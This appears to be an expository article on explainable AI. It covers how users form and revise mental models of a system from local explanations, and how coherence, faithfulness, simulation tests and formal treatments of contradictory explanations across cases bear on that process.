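# Contradictory explanations across cases and the iterative revision of a user's mental model of an AI system

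## Explanations of single cases and the picture users form from them

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or live with their decisions. Many of the most accurate systems are opaque. A neural network that scores loan applications computes each score from many learned numbers, and a loan officer would learn nothing from reading them all. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce short, readable explanations. A global explanation describes the system as a whole. A local explanation covers a single case, meaning one input and the output the system gave for it. Most techniques that work on any kind of model produce local explanations, as Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) note in *ExSum*.

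Users usually form a picture of the whole system from a handful of local explanations, and these explanations are not always consistent with one another.

### The main forms of local explanation

In an invented case, a lender's system rejects an applicant who earns $2,800 a month, already has two loans and has held the same job for six years. An explanation of the rejection could take at least five forms.

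An explanation could highlight features of the input and give the amount by which each raised or lowered the approval score, such as income −0.30, existing loans −0.12 and years in the job +0.08. LIME, one of the best-known methods of this type, generates many altered versions of the application, runs the system on all of them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, another method widely used by researchers, produces similar-looking numbers with a game-theory formula for dividing a payoff among players.

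An explanation of a single case could be a rule, such as "if income is below $3,000 and the applicant has two or more loans, reject". A method called Anchor searches for conditions like these, where any input that meets them will very probably get the same output.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered the result, for example, "with an income of $3,000, the system would have approved this application".

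The explanation could also point to a similar case from the system's training data, such as an earlier applicant whom the lender turned down. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) built a model that actually uses similar cases to decide, comparing each new input with a stock of known cases and giving it the label of the closest one.

Finally, a language model can write its own explanation in a sentence, such as "the applicant's income leaves too little room for a third repayment". It may write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) or justify its answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

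These forms differ in how far they apply beyond the case they explain. The rule covers every applicant who meets its conditions. The counterfactual covers one altered version of one application. The feature scores, taken literally, cover this applicant and perhaps some very similar ones. LIME fits a separate weighted sum around each case, and *Incremental XAI* (2024) points out that the sums for different cases need not be similar. Income might have a large weight for one applicant and almost none for the next, with both explanations correct.

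### Why users carry an explanation over to other cases

People read more into a local explanation than the one case it covers, mostly because they seldom want to know about only that case. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what will happen after a pay rise, which is already a new input. The loan officer wants to know how the system will treat tomorrow's applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether it discriminates. Drawing on cognitive science, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people seek explanations in order to generalise and predict. An explanation that supported no expectation about any other input would be of little use.

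Local explanations seldom come with a statement of their limits, so users guess how far they apply. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a system that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. One of the explanations was a set of curves showing how a single applicant's score would change as one feature changed and the others stayed fixed. All nine assumed that the trends in those curves held for other applicants too. That assumption is reasonable for a simple points table, but the system was a neural network, in which the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

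Users can also misread accurate explanations. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study with 200 participants that used models simple enough for the explanations to be true by construction. Participants still drew conclusions that the explanations did not support, and did so more readily with the formats they found easiest to understand. Those who misread an explanation tended to be overconfident about it.

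Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how wrong such a generalisation can be, using the example of a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48, a strong push towards "positive", and the word "for" a score close to zero. A reader will probably conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores filler words. Zhou and colleagues turned both parts of that conclusion into rules and checked them against other reviews. The rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48 held for only 3.1% of those words.

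That figure comes from a test that is a little unfair to the reader, who probably had no exact threshold in mind. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the threshold to −0.01, the rule held about 90% of the time, so the vaguer belief that positive words do not count against a review is fairly accurate. The belief that filler words do not affect the result is less accurate. Even with a tolerance of 0.05 either side of zero, it held for only 64% of them, so more than a third of the words the reader had dismissed were affecting the result.

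### Mental models

Psychologists call the picture that a person forms in this way a mental model. Here the term means the user's beliefs about how the system behaves and why, which they use to predict new cases. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, give the example of a novice who believes that a computer displays whatever they type and remembers it once they press "save". The belief is crude, but it lets the novice correctly predict that switching the machine off without saving will lose the work.

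Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, define the mental model as a function *h* that a person forms after seeing an input *x*, the system's output and its explanation. For any other input *x′*, *h*(*x′*) is the output the person expects, or a blank if they cannot tell. Suppose a language model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The person now expects a "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", but *h* returns a blank for "Can bats fly?" because the explanation covers only birds. The mental model is accurate to the extent that the system's actual answers match the outputs the person expects, leaving out the blanks.

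Users can have functional knowledge of a system, which is knowledge of what it does, and structural knowledge, which is knowledge of how it works inside. For someone who receives the system's decisions, functional knowledge means being able to predict its outputs. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) varied users' structural knowledge of an internet radio station that chose songs automatically. They told every participant that the station would look for music by similar artists, but taught only half of them how the program worked out which artists were similar, partly from the words people use to describe an artist's music.

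Structural knowledge is probably the better kind for repairing a system, but it does not guarantee better use. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions. Participants who had watched a video on how the assistant worked understood it better than those who had learned only how to use it, but their letters had more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that these participants trusted the assistant too much.

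Wrong mental models can cause more ordinary kinds of harm. In a proposal for a workshop on mental models of AI, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) mention programmers who believe that a coding agent cannot read the files they have told their version-control software to ignore. If the belief is false, passwords in those files may end up with an outside company.

Researchers disagree on how to find out what mental model a person holds. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that the concept is fragmented and the methods are diverse. Some researchers interview people, while others ask them to draw the system or predict its outputs. Only predictions can be compared directly with what the system does.

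### Faithfulness

Whether an explanation is true of the system is a separate question from what users make of it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unfaithful explanation that cites "employment stability" for a credit decision, although the model does not use it.

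A sensible explanation can be unfaithful. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation is correct about Morocco but misleading about how GPT-4 answers questions about pork in that country.

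A faithful explanation can be useless. Chen and colleagues observe that the complete list of a network's internal numbers is perfectly faithful, but no human can predict anything from it. An explanation can also be faithful in what it covers but leave out most of the system. Kulesza and colleagues in 2013 distinguished soundness (each part of the explanation is true) from completeness (the explanation covers the whole system).

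In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by how much it helps. This makes faithfulness measurable but blurs the distinction between predicting a system's decisions and describing how it makes them. Suppose a system rejects applicants with low incomes in a town where nearly all such applicants rent their homes. The explanation "the system rejects people who rent" would predict its decisions fairly well, even if the system doesn't use housing status. The explanation would be useful but unfaithful, and it would fail when a low-income homeowner applied.

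### The simulation test

The standard way to check a mental model is a simulation test, in which someone predicts the system's outputs on new inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and work out how to change the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal modified the second task so that the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output. Later studies mostly use their version.

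An altered input of this kind is a counterfactual input. Mayne and colleagues illustrate it with two patients whose records differ only in age. If a language model diagnoses heart disease in one and not in the other, age caused the difference, and a faithful explanation of either diagnosis should mention it. A counterfactual explanation includes both a change to the input and its effect, whereas a user given a counterfactual input must predict the effect, and often there is none.

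Here is how the scoring works, with invented numbers. A loan officer sees one application and the system's decision on it, then 20 altered versions of the application, and predicts the decision on each. She gets 12 right, or 60%. The experimenter now shows her an explanation of the original decision, and she predicts the same 20 again. This time she gets 15 right, or 75%, and the gain is 15 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the logic of the design into two lines, where *P* is the predictor, *y* the original output, *x*_cf the altered input and *e* the explanation:

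prediction before = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*_cf)

prediction after = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*_cf)

Only *e* differs between them.

The "before" score is needed because people can predict a good deal without any explanation. Suppose a second officer, working with a different system, scores 16 out of 20 both before and after. Her final score of 80% is higher than the first officer's 75%, but the explanation did not improve her predictions. She may have used common sense about who gets loans, or simply repeated the original decision each time, which works well when small changes seldom affect the decision. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, users who had seen examples but no explanations correctly predicted about 63% of a model's verdicts on film reviews and 71% of another model's estimates of people's incomes, where flipping a coin would give 50%.

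A high "before" score also leaves less room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest possible gain. For the first officer, the result is (75 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 0.375. A value of 1 means the explanation made her predictions perfect, 0 means it did not help, and a negative value means it misled her.

A test of whether explanations help people predict a system must use inputs that differ from the explained ones, since many explanations give the output away. Participants must also predict what the system will do, which may not be the right answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, presented the language model as a "robot" and told people to predict the robot's answer and leave their own opinion aside. It is harder to remove the effect of practice, because people who predict the same items twice may do better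 the second time just from having thought about them longer. Measuring that effect requires a comparison group that repeats the test without an explanation.

A simulation test measures functional knowledge. A user passes by predicting the system's behavior correctly, whatever they believe about its mechanism and whether or not the system behaves well. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to act consistently with their own explanations, gives the example of a model that explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a user can predict every refusal from it, including the unreasonable ones.

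### When the next case does not fit

The loan officer reads that income was the main reason for turning down the rejected applicant, who earns $2,800 a month, and concludes that the system rejects people who earn less than $3,000. The system then approves the next applicant, who earns $2,500, and gives a long record of steady employment as the reason, even though the first applicant had also worked steadily, with six years in the same job.

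The officer could reasonably blame the contradiction on the explanations, the system or her own conclusion. Jacovi and colleagues favour the last of these. They don't consider the contradiction a failure, because the user can revise the mental model, test it on further cases and repeat this until no more contradictions turn up. They call the resulting model "coherent". This raises the questions of what a user should conclude when explanations of different cases contradict each other, and whether resolving the contradictions leads to an accurate picture of the system or only to one that the user has not yet tested on a case that would contradict it.

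## What it means for a mental model to be coherent across cases

Jacovi and colleagues define a successful explanation as one that leaves the user with a mental model that is coherent across cases. Coherence mainly requires that further observations do not contradict the model. They give the example of a ball hidden under a cup. Someone who believes that objects continue to exist when out of sight expects to find the ball on lifting the cup, and does. Finding it would contradict the belief that hidden objects vanish.

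Chen and colleagues' function *h*, which gives the output a user expects for an input, or a blank if they cannot tell, allows a more exact statement. Let *f*(*x*) be the system's actual output for the input *x*, and let *S* be the set of cases the user has checked. The mental model is coherent on *S* if

*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* where *h*(*x*) is not a blank.

Accuracy depends on all the inputs the system might receive, so a mental model can be coherent on ten cases and wrong about most of the next thousand. The formula also covers only outputs, but a mental model includes beliefs about why the system produces them.

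Because the definition depends on the user's beliefs, the same explanation can succeed with one user and fail with another. Success is also provisional, since a user who has found no contradiction may not have looked long enough.

### Why coherence and not correctness

Jacovi and colleagues do not require an explanation to be faithful to how the system reached its output, although correctness in this sense would be a more obvious standard than coherence. They give two reasons. A readable explanation of a large network has to leave out most of what happened, so it probably can't be completely faithful, and usually nobody has a true account to compare it with. They also point out that people accept explanations from one another all the time without any guarantee that they are correct. They still consider faithfulness useful, because it helps produce coherent mental models, but not necessary.

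The first is a good reason to test explanations by coherence, but a weaker reason to define success as coherence. A jury did not see the crime, so it has to judge by how well the evidence fits together, but convicting an innocent person is still a mistake however well the evidence fits. Jacovi and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that people deem an explanation "correct enough" after a sufficient search for contradictions, which treats coherence as a stand-in for correctness.

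The comparison with human explanations is less convincing. A listener can fill the gaps in a friend's explanation fairly well because the two have similar minds. Jacovi and colleagues themselves warn that people fill the gaps in explanations of AI systems the same way, by imagining what they would have done in the system's place, and that this can lead them to false conclusions.

### Where the idea comes from

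In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity, the usual explanation for why people group some things into a category and not others, was too loose because any two things are alike in countless ways. They proposed that people's theories about the world determine which likenesses matter. For example, party guests may think that someone who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk. Jumping into pools isn't part of anyone's concept of drunkenness, but it fits the guests' theory of what alcohol does to people. A loan officer's theory of lending will likewise affect which applicants she regards as similar, and therefore which decisions she sees as contradictory.

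The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a related view in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), that scientists explain things by unifying them, and developed it further in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989). In the later paper, he argues that nobody can judge an explanation on its own, because it counts as an explanation only as part of a larger set. The best set derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning it must be hard for an argument to qualify as an instance of them.

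Kitcher imagines someone who explains the path of Mars with a pattern of argument and agrees that the same pattern yields the path of Venus, but refuses to accept it as an explanation of Venus's path. He calls this person's views about explanation incoherent. A loan officer would be in much the same position if she accepted "income below $3,000" as the whole reason for one rejection but did not expect the next applicant with an income below $3,000 to be rejected.

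Paul Thagard, also a philosopher, produced a theory of coherence precise enough to run on a computer. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, sets out seven principles, which in simplified form are:

1. Symmetry: if one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with any other hypotheses it needs to do so. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker the coherence.
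3. Analogy: similar hypotheses that explain similar things cohere.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other "incohere", or resist fitting together.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same thing also incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they work together in an explanation.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with the rest, and a hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and many remain unexplained.

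Thagard's program, ECHO, can be applied to the two loan decisions. Under the income hypothesis, the lender's system rejects everyone who earns less than $3,000. Under the loans hypothesis, it rejects such people only if they already have two loans. Both hypotheses explain why the system rejected the applicant who earns $2,800 and has two loans, so they compete. But the system approved the applicant who earns $2,500, which contradicts the income hypothesis. If that applicant has no loans, the loans hypothesis explains the approval.

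ECHO represents each hypothesis and each observation as a node in a network, with an activation *a* that runs from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance). With Thagard's standard settings, a link between two coherent propositions has a weight of 0.04 and a link between two incoherent ones −0.06. Each observation also has a link of 0.04 to a special node whose activation is always 1, which is how the program implements data priority. All the other nodes start at 0. At every step, the program multiplies each neighbour's activation by the weight of the link and adds up the results to get a node's net input *n*. It then updates the node:

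new *a* = 0.95*a* + *n*(1 − *a*) if *n* is positive

new *a* = 0.95*a* + *n*(*a* + 1) if it is not

In the loan example, the loans hypothesis settles at about 0.61 and the income hypothesis at about −0.53.

For Thagard, coherence is a matter of degree, and a hypothesis must explain something to gain it. Jacovi and colleagues state a weaker condition, that nothing contradicts the mental model, although they expect a coherent model to support predictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* illustrates the difference with three beliefs: that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs are consistent but unrelated, so they are neither coherent nor incoherent.

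### How coherence differs from other measures

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what happened inside the system, while coherence is how well the user's beliefs match the system's behaviour. A faithful explanation can still leave the user with an incoherent model. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a system that classifies the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an explanation that highlights "Mexican". One user may think the system is responding to the name of a country, and another to a type of food. The highlighting is accurate, but the two users will make different predictions about "Best Indian I've ever had!" and "Best fish I've ever had!", and at least one of them may be wrong. An unfaithful explanation can also leave the user with a coherent model, as when "the system rejects people who rent" predicts the system's decisions without describing how it makes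 them.

In an appendix, Jacovi and colleagues review the measures that researchers use as proxies for faithfulness and argue that each is a partial test of coherence.

One measure checks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. If they do not, a user who applies the explanation of one case to a similar case will meet a contradiction. The measure assumes that explanations should carry over between similar cases and that they are a good proxy for the user's mental model. Both assumptions can fail. If a system has a sharp income cut-off at $3,000, the explanations for applicants earning $2,990 and $3,010 should differ, and a user who knows about the cut-off will see no contradiction. A system that explained every decision with the words "overall profile" would get a perfect score. A variant of the measure compares two systems that behave alike and checks whether their explanations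 are also alike.

Fidelity is closer to coherence. To measure it, researchers build a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the complicated one, and count how often the two agree. The surrogate is in effect a hypothesis about the system, and every disagreement contradicts it. But the hypothesis comes from the surrogate's builders, and the user may misread it or remember only part of it. A ten-rule surrogate that agrees with the system 97% of the time is of limited help to someone who remembers only two of the rules. Some surrogates, including LIME's, imitate the system only near a single case, so Jacovi and colleagues consider their connection to coherence weaker.

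Researchers can also build a system whose reasoning they know. They might put a watermark on all the training images in one category so that the system learns to rely on it, then check whether the explanations point to the watermark. This is the only one of these tests with a true answer to compare against, but its results are strong evidence only for images that have the watermark.

The simulation test comes closest, because it examines the user's own expectations. Jacovi and colleagues call it a special case of coherence that looks for contradictions only in the final output. A wrong prediction proves that the user's mental model conflicts with the system somewhere, but doesn't show where. The test also produces a percentage, whereas coherence is all or nothing. A loan officer who predicts 15 of 20 decisions correctly scores 75%, but her mental model is incoherent because the other five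 decisions contradict it. The percentage is more informative for most practical purposes, since few people will ever have a mental model of a neural network that nothing contradicts, and it matters a good deal whether they are wrong in one case out of 20 or in ten.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

Jacovi and colleagues describe a system that correctly labels a picture of a cat as a carnivore. The explanation given to the user is that the system recognised whiskers. The user assumes these were the cat's whiskers, but the system had mistaken long grass in the background for whiskers. As long as every whiskered animal the user sees is standing in long grass, and no other animal is, the user's predictions will be right and the mental model coherent. A tortoise photographed in long grass might be the first contradiction, because the user would expect "non-carnivore" and the system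 would probably answer "carnivore".

We can calculate the height of a tower from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Kitcher believed that unification could account for this difference between calculating and explaining, because the patterns of argument that best unify our beliefs derive the length of shadows from the height of towers. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that his theory is intrinsically unable to account for the one-way direction of explanation. If that is right, a set of beliefs can fit together very well and still mistake effects for causes.

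Unlike someone who can only look at towers, users of an AI system can change the input. Removing the grass from the picture and leaving the cat alone would show within seconds that something was wrong with the whiskers theory. The wrong-reasons case is therefore mainly a warning against relying on whatever cases happen to come along.

Some wrong reasons will pass any such test. Suppose a lender's system multiplies monthly income by 12 and rejects anyone below $36,000, while the user believes that it simply rejects anyone earning less than $3,000 a month. No application could reveal the mistake. It would not harm an applicant, who only needs to know what the system will decide, but it could mislead an engineer who had to change the cut-off.

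### Mental models that nothing could contradict

A user who concludes that "the system looks at the whole application and weighs everything up" will never meet a contradiction, because *h* returns a blank for every input and the condition therefore holds for any set of cases. Under a strict reading of the definition, the explanation that produced this mental model was completely successful.

Jacovi and colleagues clearly don't want this, since they expect explanations to support predictions. But the gap is real, and smaller versions of it are more troubling than the extreme one. Suppose two loan officers each look at 20 applications. One predicts the system's decision on all 20 and gets 17 right. The other predicts only four, all correctly, and says she cannot tell about the rest. Only the second has a coherent mental model, though the first knows far more about the system.

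Kitcher and Thagard both have ways of excluding vague theories. Kitcher's requirement of stringency counts against any pattern so loose that every argument fits it. Thagard's seventh principle counts against theories that explain too little. His example is an economic theory that explains the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but not the many similar events. Economists would reject it even if no rival explained those two crashes better. For mental models, the simplest fix is to report the share of cases in which the user was willing to make a prediction alongside the number of contradictions. That share is 100% for the first officer and 20% for the second.

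### Coherent mental models that disagree

Two users can also have coherent mental models that lead to opposite predictions. In another of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, the system labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation is a picture of a tiger from the training data that influenced the decision. One user concludes that the system recognises members of the cat family. The other concludes that it takes striped fur as a sign of a carnivore. Both beliefs fit everything the users have seen, but only the second user would expect the system to label a zebra a carnivore.

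Jacovi and colleagues then imagine that the system wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore and gives the same tiger as the explanation. If both users saw this, the lion would contradict the belief about the cat family and fit the belief about stripes. Until then, the definition gives no reason to prefer either belief. But Thagard's theory treats them as competitors, because they explain the same observation, and it favours whichever explains more with fewer assumptions. This doesn't guarantee truth either, since a neural network need not work in the way people find simplest.

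### Coherence and truth

Pure coherentism is the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, any such theory faces an obvious objection, the isolation objection. If coherence is purely a relation among beliefs, a coherent set of them could be completely detached from reality, like the plot of a well-constructed novel. A closely related objection is that any coherent set of beliefs could have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it.

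Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, as Thagard does with data priority. Critics reply that this abandons the theory. Laurence BonJour, once a leading coherentist, eventually gave up coherentism. Susan Haack welcomed his concession, saying that coherentism cannot allow experience to be relevant to justifying beliefs about the world.

The isolation objection largely does not apply to Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because it requires a mental model to agree with what the system does, which the user does not control. A loan officer may have a consistent theory of the lender's system, but if she predicts a rejection and the system approves the application, the approval counts against her theory. The objection about equally coherent alternatives still applies to every case the user has not checked.

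The isolation objection is much more serious for a user who checks the system's explanations only against one another. The encyclopedia entry gives a proof by Erik Olsson that shows why. Let *A* be a claim, and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be two reports that *A* is true. Suppose that neither report is evidence for *A* by itself, so that *P*(*A* | *E*₁) = *P*(*A* | *E*₂) = *P*(*A*), and that the reports are independent, in the sense that once it is settled whether *A* is true, one report makes the other no more or less likely. It follows that

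*P*(*A* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = *P*(*A*).

Coherence across explanations can strengthen the evidence they individually provide, but it cannot make uninformative explanations informative. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a system relies on income, and that its explanations mention income 80% of the time whether it does or not. After two explanations that mention income, or 200, the chance is still 30%. If the explanations mentioned income 80% of the time when the system relied on it and only 50% of the time when it did not, one such explanation would raise the chance to 41% and two would raise it to 52%. A language model that writes a plausible justification for every decision, regardless of how it reached the decision, could therefore produce a long and consistent series of explanations from which the user would learn nothing about its reasons.

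A user can see that the system approved an application and that the words "steady employment" appeared on the screen, but not that steady employment was the reason. The user has to test that belief through the outputs it leads them to expect. If steady employment tipped the decision, the system should reject the same application with a job that began last month, and the user can submit that version to check.

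## When two explanations contradict each other

An explanation of one decision can conflict with another decision only if it implies something about cases beyond its own. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who explains his choice of dinner by saying that he prefers sausages to poultry. His friends will expect him to choose sausages next time. Such implications are the explanation's commitments. A contradiction is a conflict between the commitments of two explanations, or between a commitment and what the system does.

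Two different outputs don't necessarily contradict each other, but their explanations can. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that advises a user against one film because it is a horror film and recommends another for the same reason. Both pieces of advice might be good, but one explanation implies that the user dislikes horror films and the other that the user likes them.

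Whether two statements conflict can also depend on what they refer to. "There is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" conflict only if they are about the same image, but "a woman is a person" and "a woman is not a person" always conflict. Even a clear conflict does not show which explanation is wrong. Camburu and colleagues point out that both could be accurate if the system detected the dog while answering one question about the image and missed it while answering another.

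### Types of contradiction

Dix and colleagues write *X* for an earlier input, *d*_X for the system's decision on it and *e*_X for the explanation. For a later case, they write *Y*, *d*_Y and *e*_Y. They write *e*_X[*Y*] for the earlier explanation applied to the later input, so if *e*_X is a rule, *e*_X[*Y*] is the decision the rule gives for *Y*. The symbol ≁ means "apparently contradicts", and ∼ means "agrees with". A prime, as in *d*′_X, marks a decision or explanation from a model that has since changed, usually because its developers trained it on new data. Most of the everyday examples in the table are theirs.

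| Conflict | Notation | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| New output against old explanation | *d*_Y ≁ *e*_X[*Y*] | Someone likes a Fiat 500 because it is small, then wants a Humvee. |
| Old output against new explanation | *d*_X ≁ *e*_Y[*X*] | Someone buys a Fiat 500, then turns down a Mini because it is small. |
| Outputs agree, reasons differ | *d*_Y ∼ *e*_X[*Y*] but *e*_X ≁ *e*_Y | Someone likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small, then a blue Mini because it is blue. |
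| Changed model, new output for the same input | *d*′_X ≠ *d*_X | A doctor changes a patient's treatment after reading a new article in *The Lancet*. |
| Changed model, same output for a new reason | *d*′_X = *d*_X but *e*′_X ≁ *e*_X | A nutritionist has always recommended a varied diet for its vitamins, and now recommends it for the gut bacteria. |

The lender's system produced two of these conflicts at once. The loan officer took the old explanation to mean that an income below $3,000 leads to rejection, and the new approval contradicts that reading. The new explanation cites steady employment, but the rejected applicant had a steady job too, so the old rejection contradicts the new explanation. A user can easily miss a conflict between a new explanation and an old output, because finding it means rechecking cases that seemed settled.

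When the outputs agree and only the reasons differ, it is less clear that anything is wrong. Suppose someone likes a Fiat because it is small and a Mini because it is blue. These reasons conflict only if the first meant that nothing but size mattered. Dix and colleagues add that the speaker may have been comparing the Fiat with an SUV, and the blue Mini with one in red, white and blue stripes. Offering the speaker a small red car and a large blue one would help show whether only size matters.

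An old explanation can also conflict with a decision on a new case because the model has changed (*d*′_Y ≁ *e*_X[*Y*]). If the lender retrains its system over a weekend, an explanation that was correct on Friday may no longer hold on Monday. A loan officer who does not know about the retraining will try to use one mental model to make sense of two different systems.

Explanations made of feature scores can conflict in the same way as rules. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes a system with two numerical features that outputs 1 when both have the same sign. LIME gave the same explanation for the inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5), assigning an importance of 0.44 to the second feature and none to the first. Yet the inputs differ only in the first feature, and the system gives them different outputs.

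In *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), Bove, Laugel and colleagues classify contradictions by the source of the conflicting information. Parts of a single explanation can compete, one method can give unstable explanations of similar cases, and different methods, such as LIME and SHAP, can give incompatible explanations of the same case. The types of contradiction that Dix and colleagues describe all involve one method applied to several cases or versions of a model, so they mostly subdivide what Bove and colleagues call instability.

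### A formal definition

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, define inconsistency precisely enough to calculate it. A user submits one input after another and each time receives an output and an explanation. If the explanations so far are *E*₀, *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ, then

(*E*₀, …, *E*ₙ) ⊨ (*x*, *y*)

means that together they commit the system to the output *y* for the input *x*. The sequence of explanations is inconsistent if it entails two different outputs for the same input.

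The symbol ⊨, read as "entails", stands for how the user interprets the explanations. Paulino-Passos and Toni don't specify an interpretation, so the same explanations can be inconsistent under one and consistent under another.

In their main example, each input consists of two numbers, *f* and *g*, and the output is 0 or 1. The user starts with (5, 0). The system outputs 1 and gives the explanation

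*E*₀: if *f* > 0, the output is 1.

Next the user tries (20, 5). Since 20 is greater than 0, *E*₀ implies an output of 1. But the system outputs 0, with the explanation

*E*₁: if *f* > 10 and *g* > 3, the output is 0.

A user might naively assume that every rule applies whenever its conditions are met. The two explanations are then inconsistent, because the input (20, 5) meets the conditions of both rules, and one gives 1 and the other gives 0.

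Another user might let the more specific rule win. One rule is more specific than another if every input that meets its conditions also meets the other's. Any number above 10 is also above 0, so *E*₁ is more specific than *E*₀. It therefore decides the output for (20, 5), the explanations entail only 0, and the inconsistency is gone. The two interpretations differ only for inputs that meet the conditions of both rules:

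| Input (*f*, *g*) | *E*₀ | *E*₁ | Every rule applies | More specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| (20, 2) | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| (20, 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| (−4, 5) | – | – | – | – |

People routinely interpret ordinary statements this way. Few customers would see a contradiction between "open every day" on a shop door and "closed on 25 December" underneath it.

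Specificity reconciles the two explanations, but the user's prediction still failed. After reading *E*₀, the user expected 1 for (20, 5) and got 0, so the new output contradicts the old explanation. The user can add an exception to the mental model, but nothing in *E*₀ indicated that there was one.

Specificity also doesn't resolve the conflict between the two loan decisions. Some people with low incomes have no steady job, and some people with steady jobs have high incomes, so neither "reject if income is below $3,000" nor "approve if employment is steady" is more specific than the other. For such conflicts, Paulino-Passos and Toni describe a sceptical interpretation, under which the explanations entail no output. The loan officer would then have no expectation about anyone with a low income and a steady job, including the two applicants whose decisions she has already seen. Paulino-Passos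 and Toni regard it as a failure of explanation when a case the system has already explained becomes unexplained again.

### Non-monotonic reasoning

In mathematics, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more premises. Everyday reasoning is often non-monotonic, meaning that new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) gives the example of a bird called Tweety, who we conclude can fly because most birds fly. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we take back that conclusion but still believe that most birds fly. In the same way, *E*₀ alone entails an output of 1 for (20, 5), but *E*₀ and *E*₁ together entail 0 if the more specific rule takes precedence.

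A commitment is of little use if the system can withdraw it at any time. Paulino-Passos and Toni call an explanation method interaction-stable if it never replaces an explanation it has already given. A method without this property could respond to the output for (20, 5) by changing *E*₀ to "if *f* > 0 and *g* ≤ 3, the output is 1". The record would then contain no contradiction, although the user had relied on the original rule. Methods that explain each case without regard to the others are always interaction-stable. But the property does not stop a dishonest provider from tailoring each new explanation to fit the past ones.

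Cautious monotonicity is the principle that confirming one expectation should not overturn another. If *A* entails both *a* and *b*, then *A* and *a* together should still entail *b*. In an example from Kraus and colleagues, we expect rain tonight and expect a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow. If it does rain, we should still expect Fireball to win.

A variation on the two-feature example breaks this principle. The user has seen only *E*₀, and so expects an output of 1 for both (20, 5) and (20, −10). The user tries (20, 5) and gets 1, as expected, but the explanation is now a pair of rules:

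if *f* > 10 and *g* ≤ 0, the output is 0;

if *f* > 10 and *g* > 0, the output is 1.

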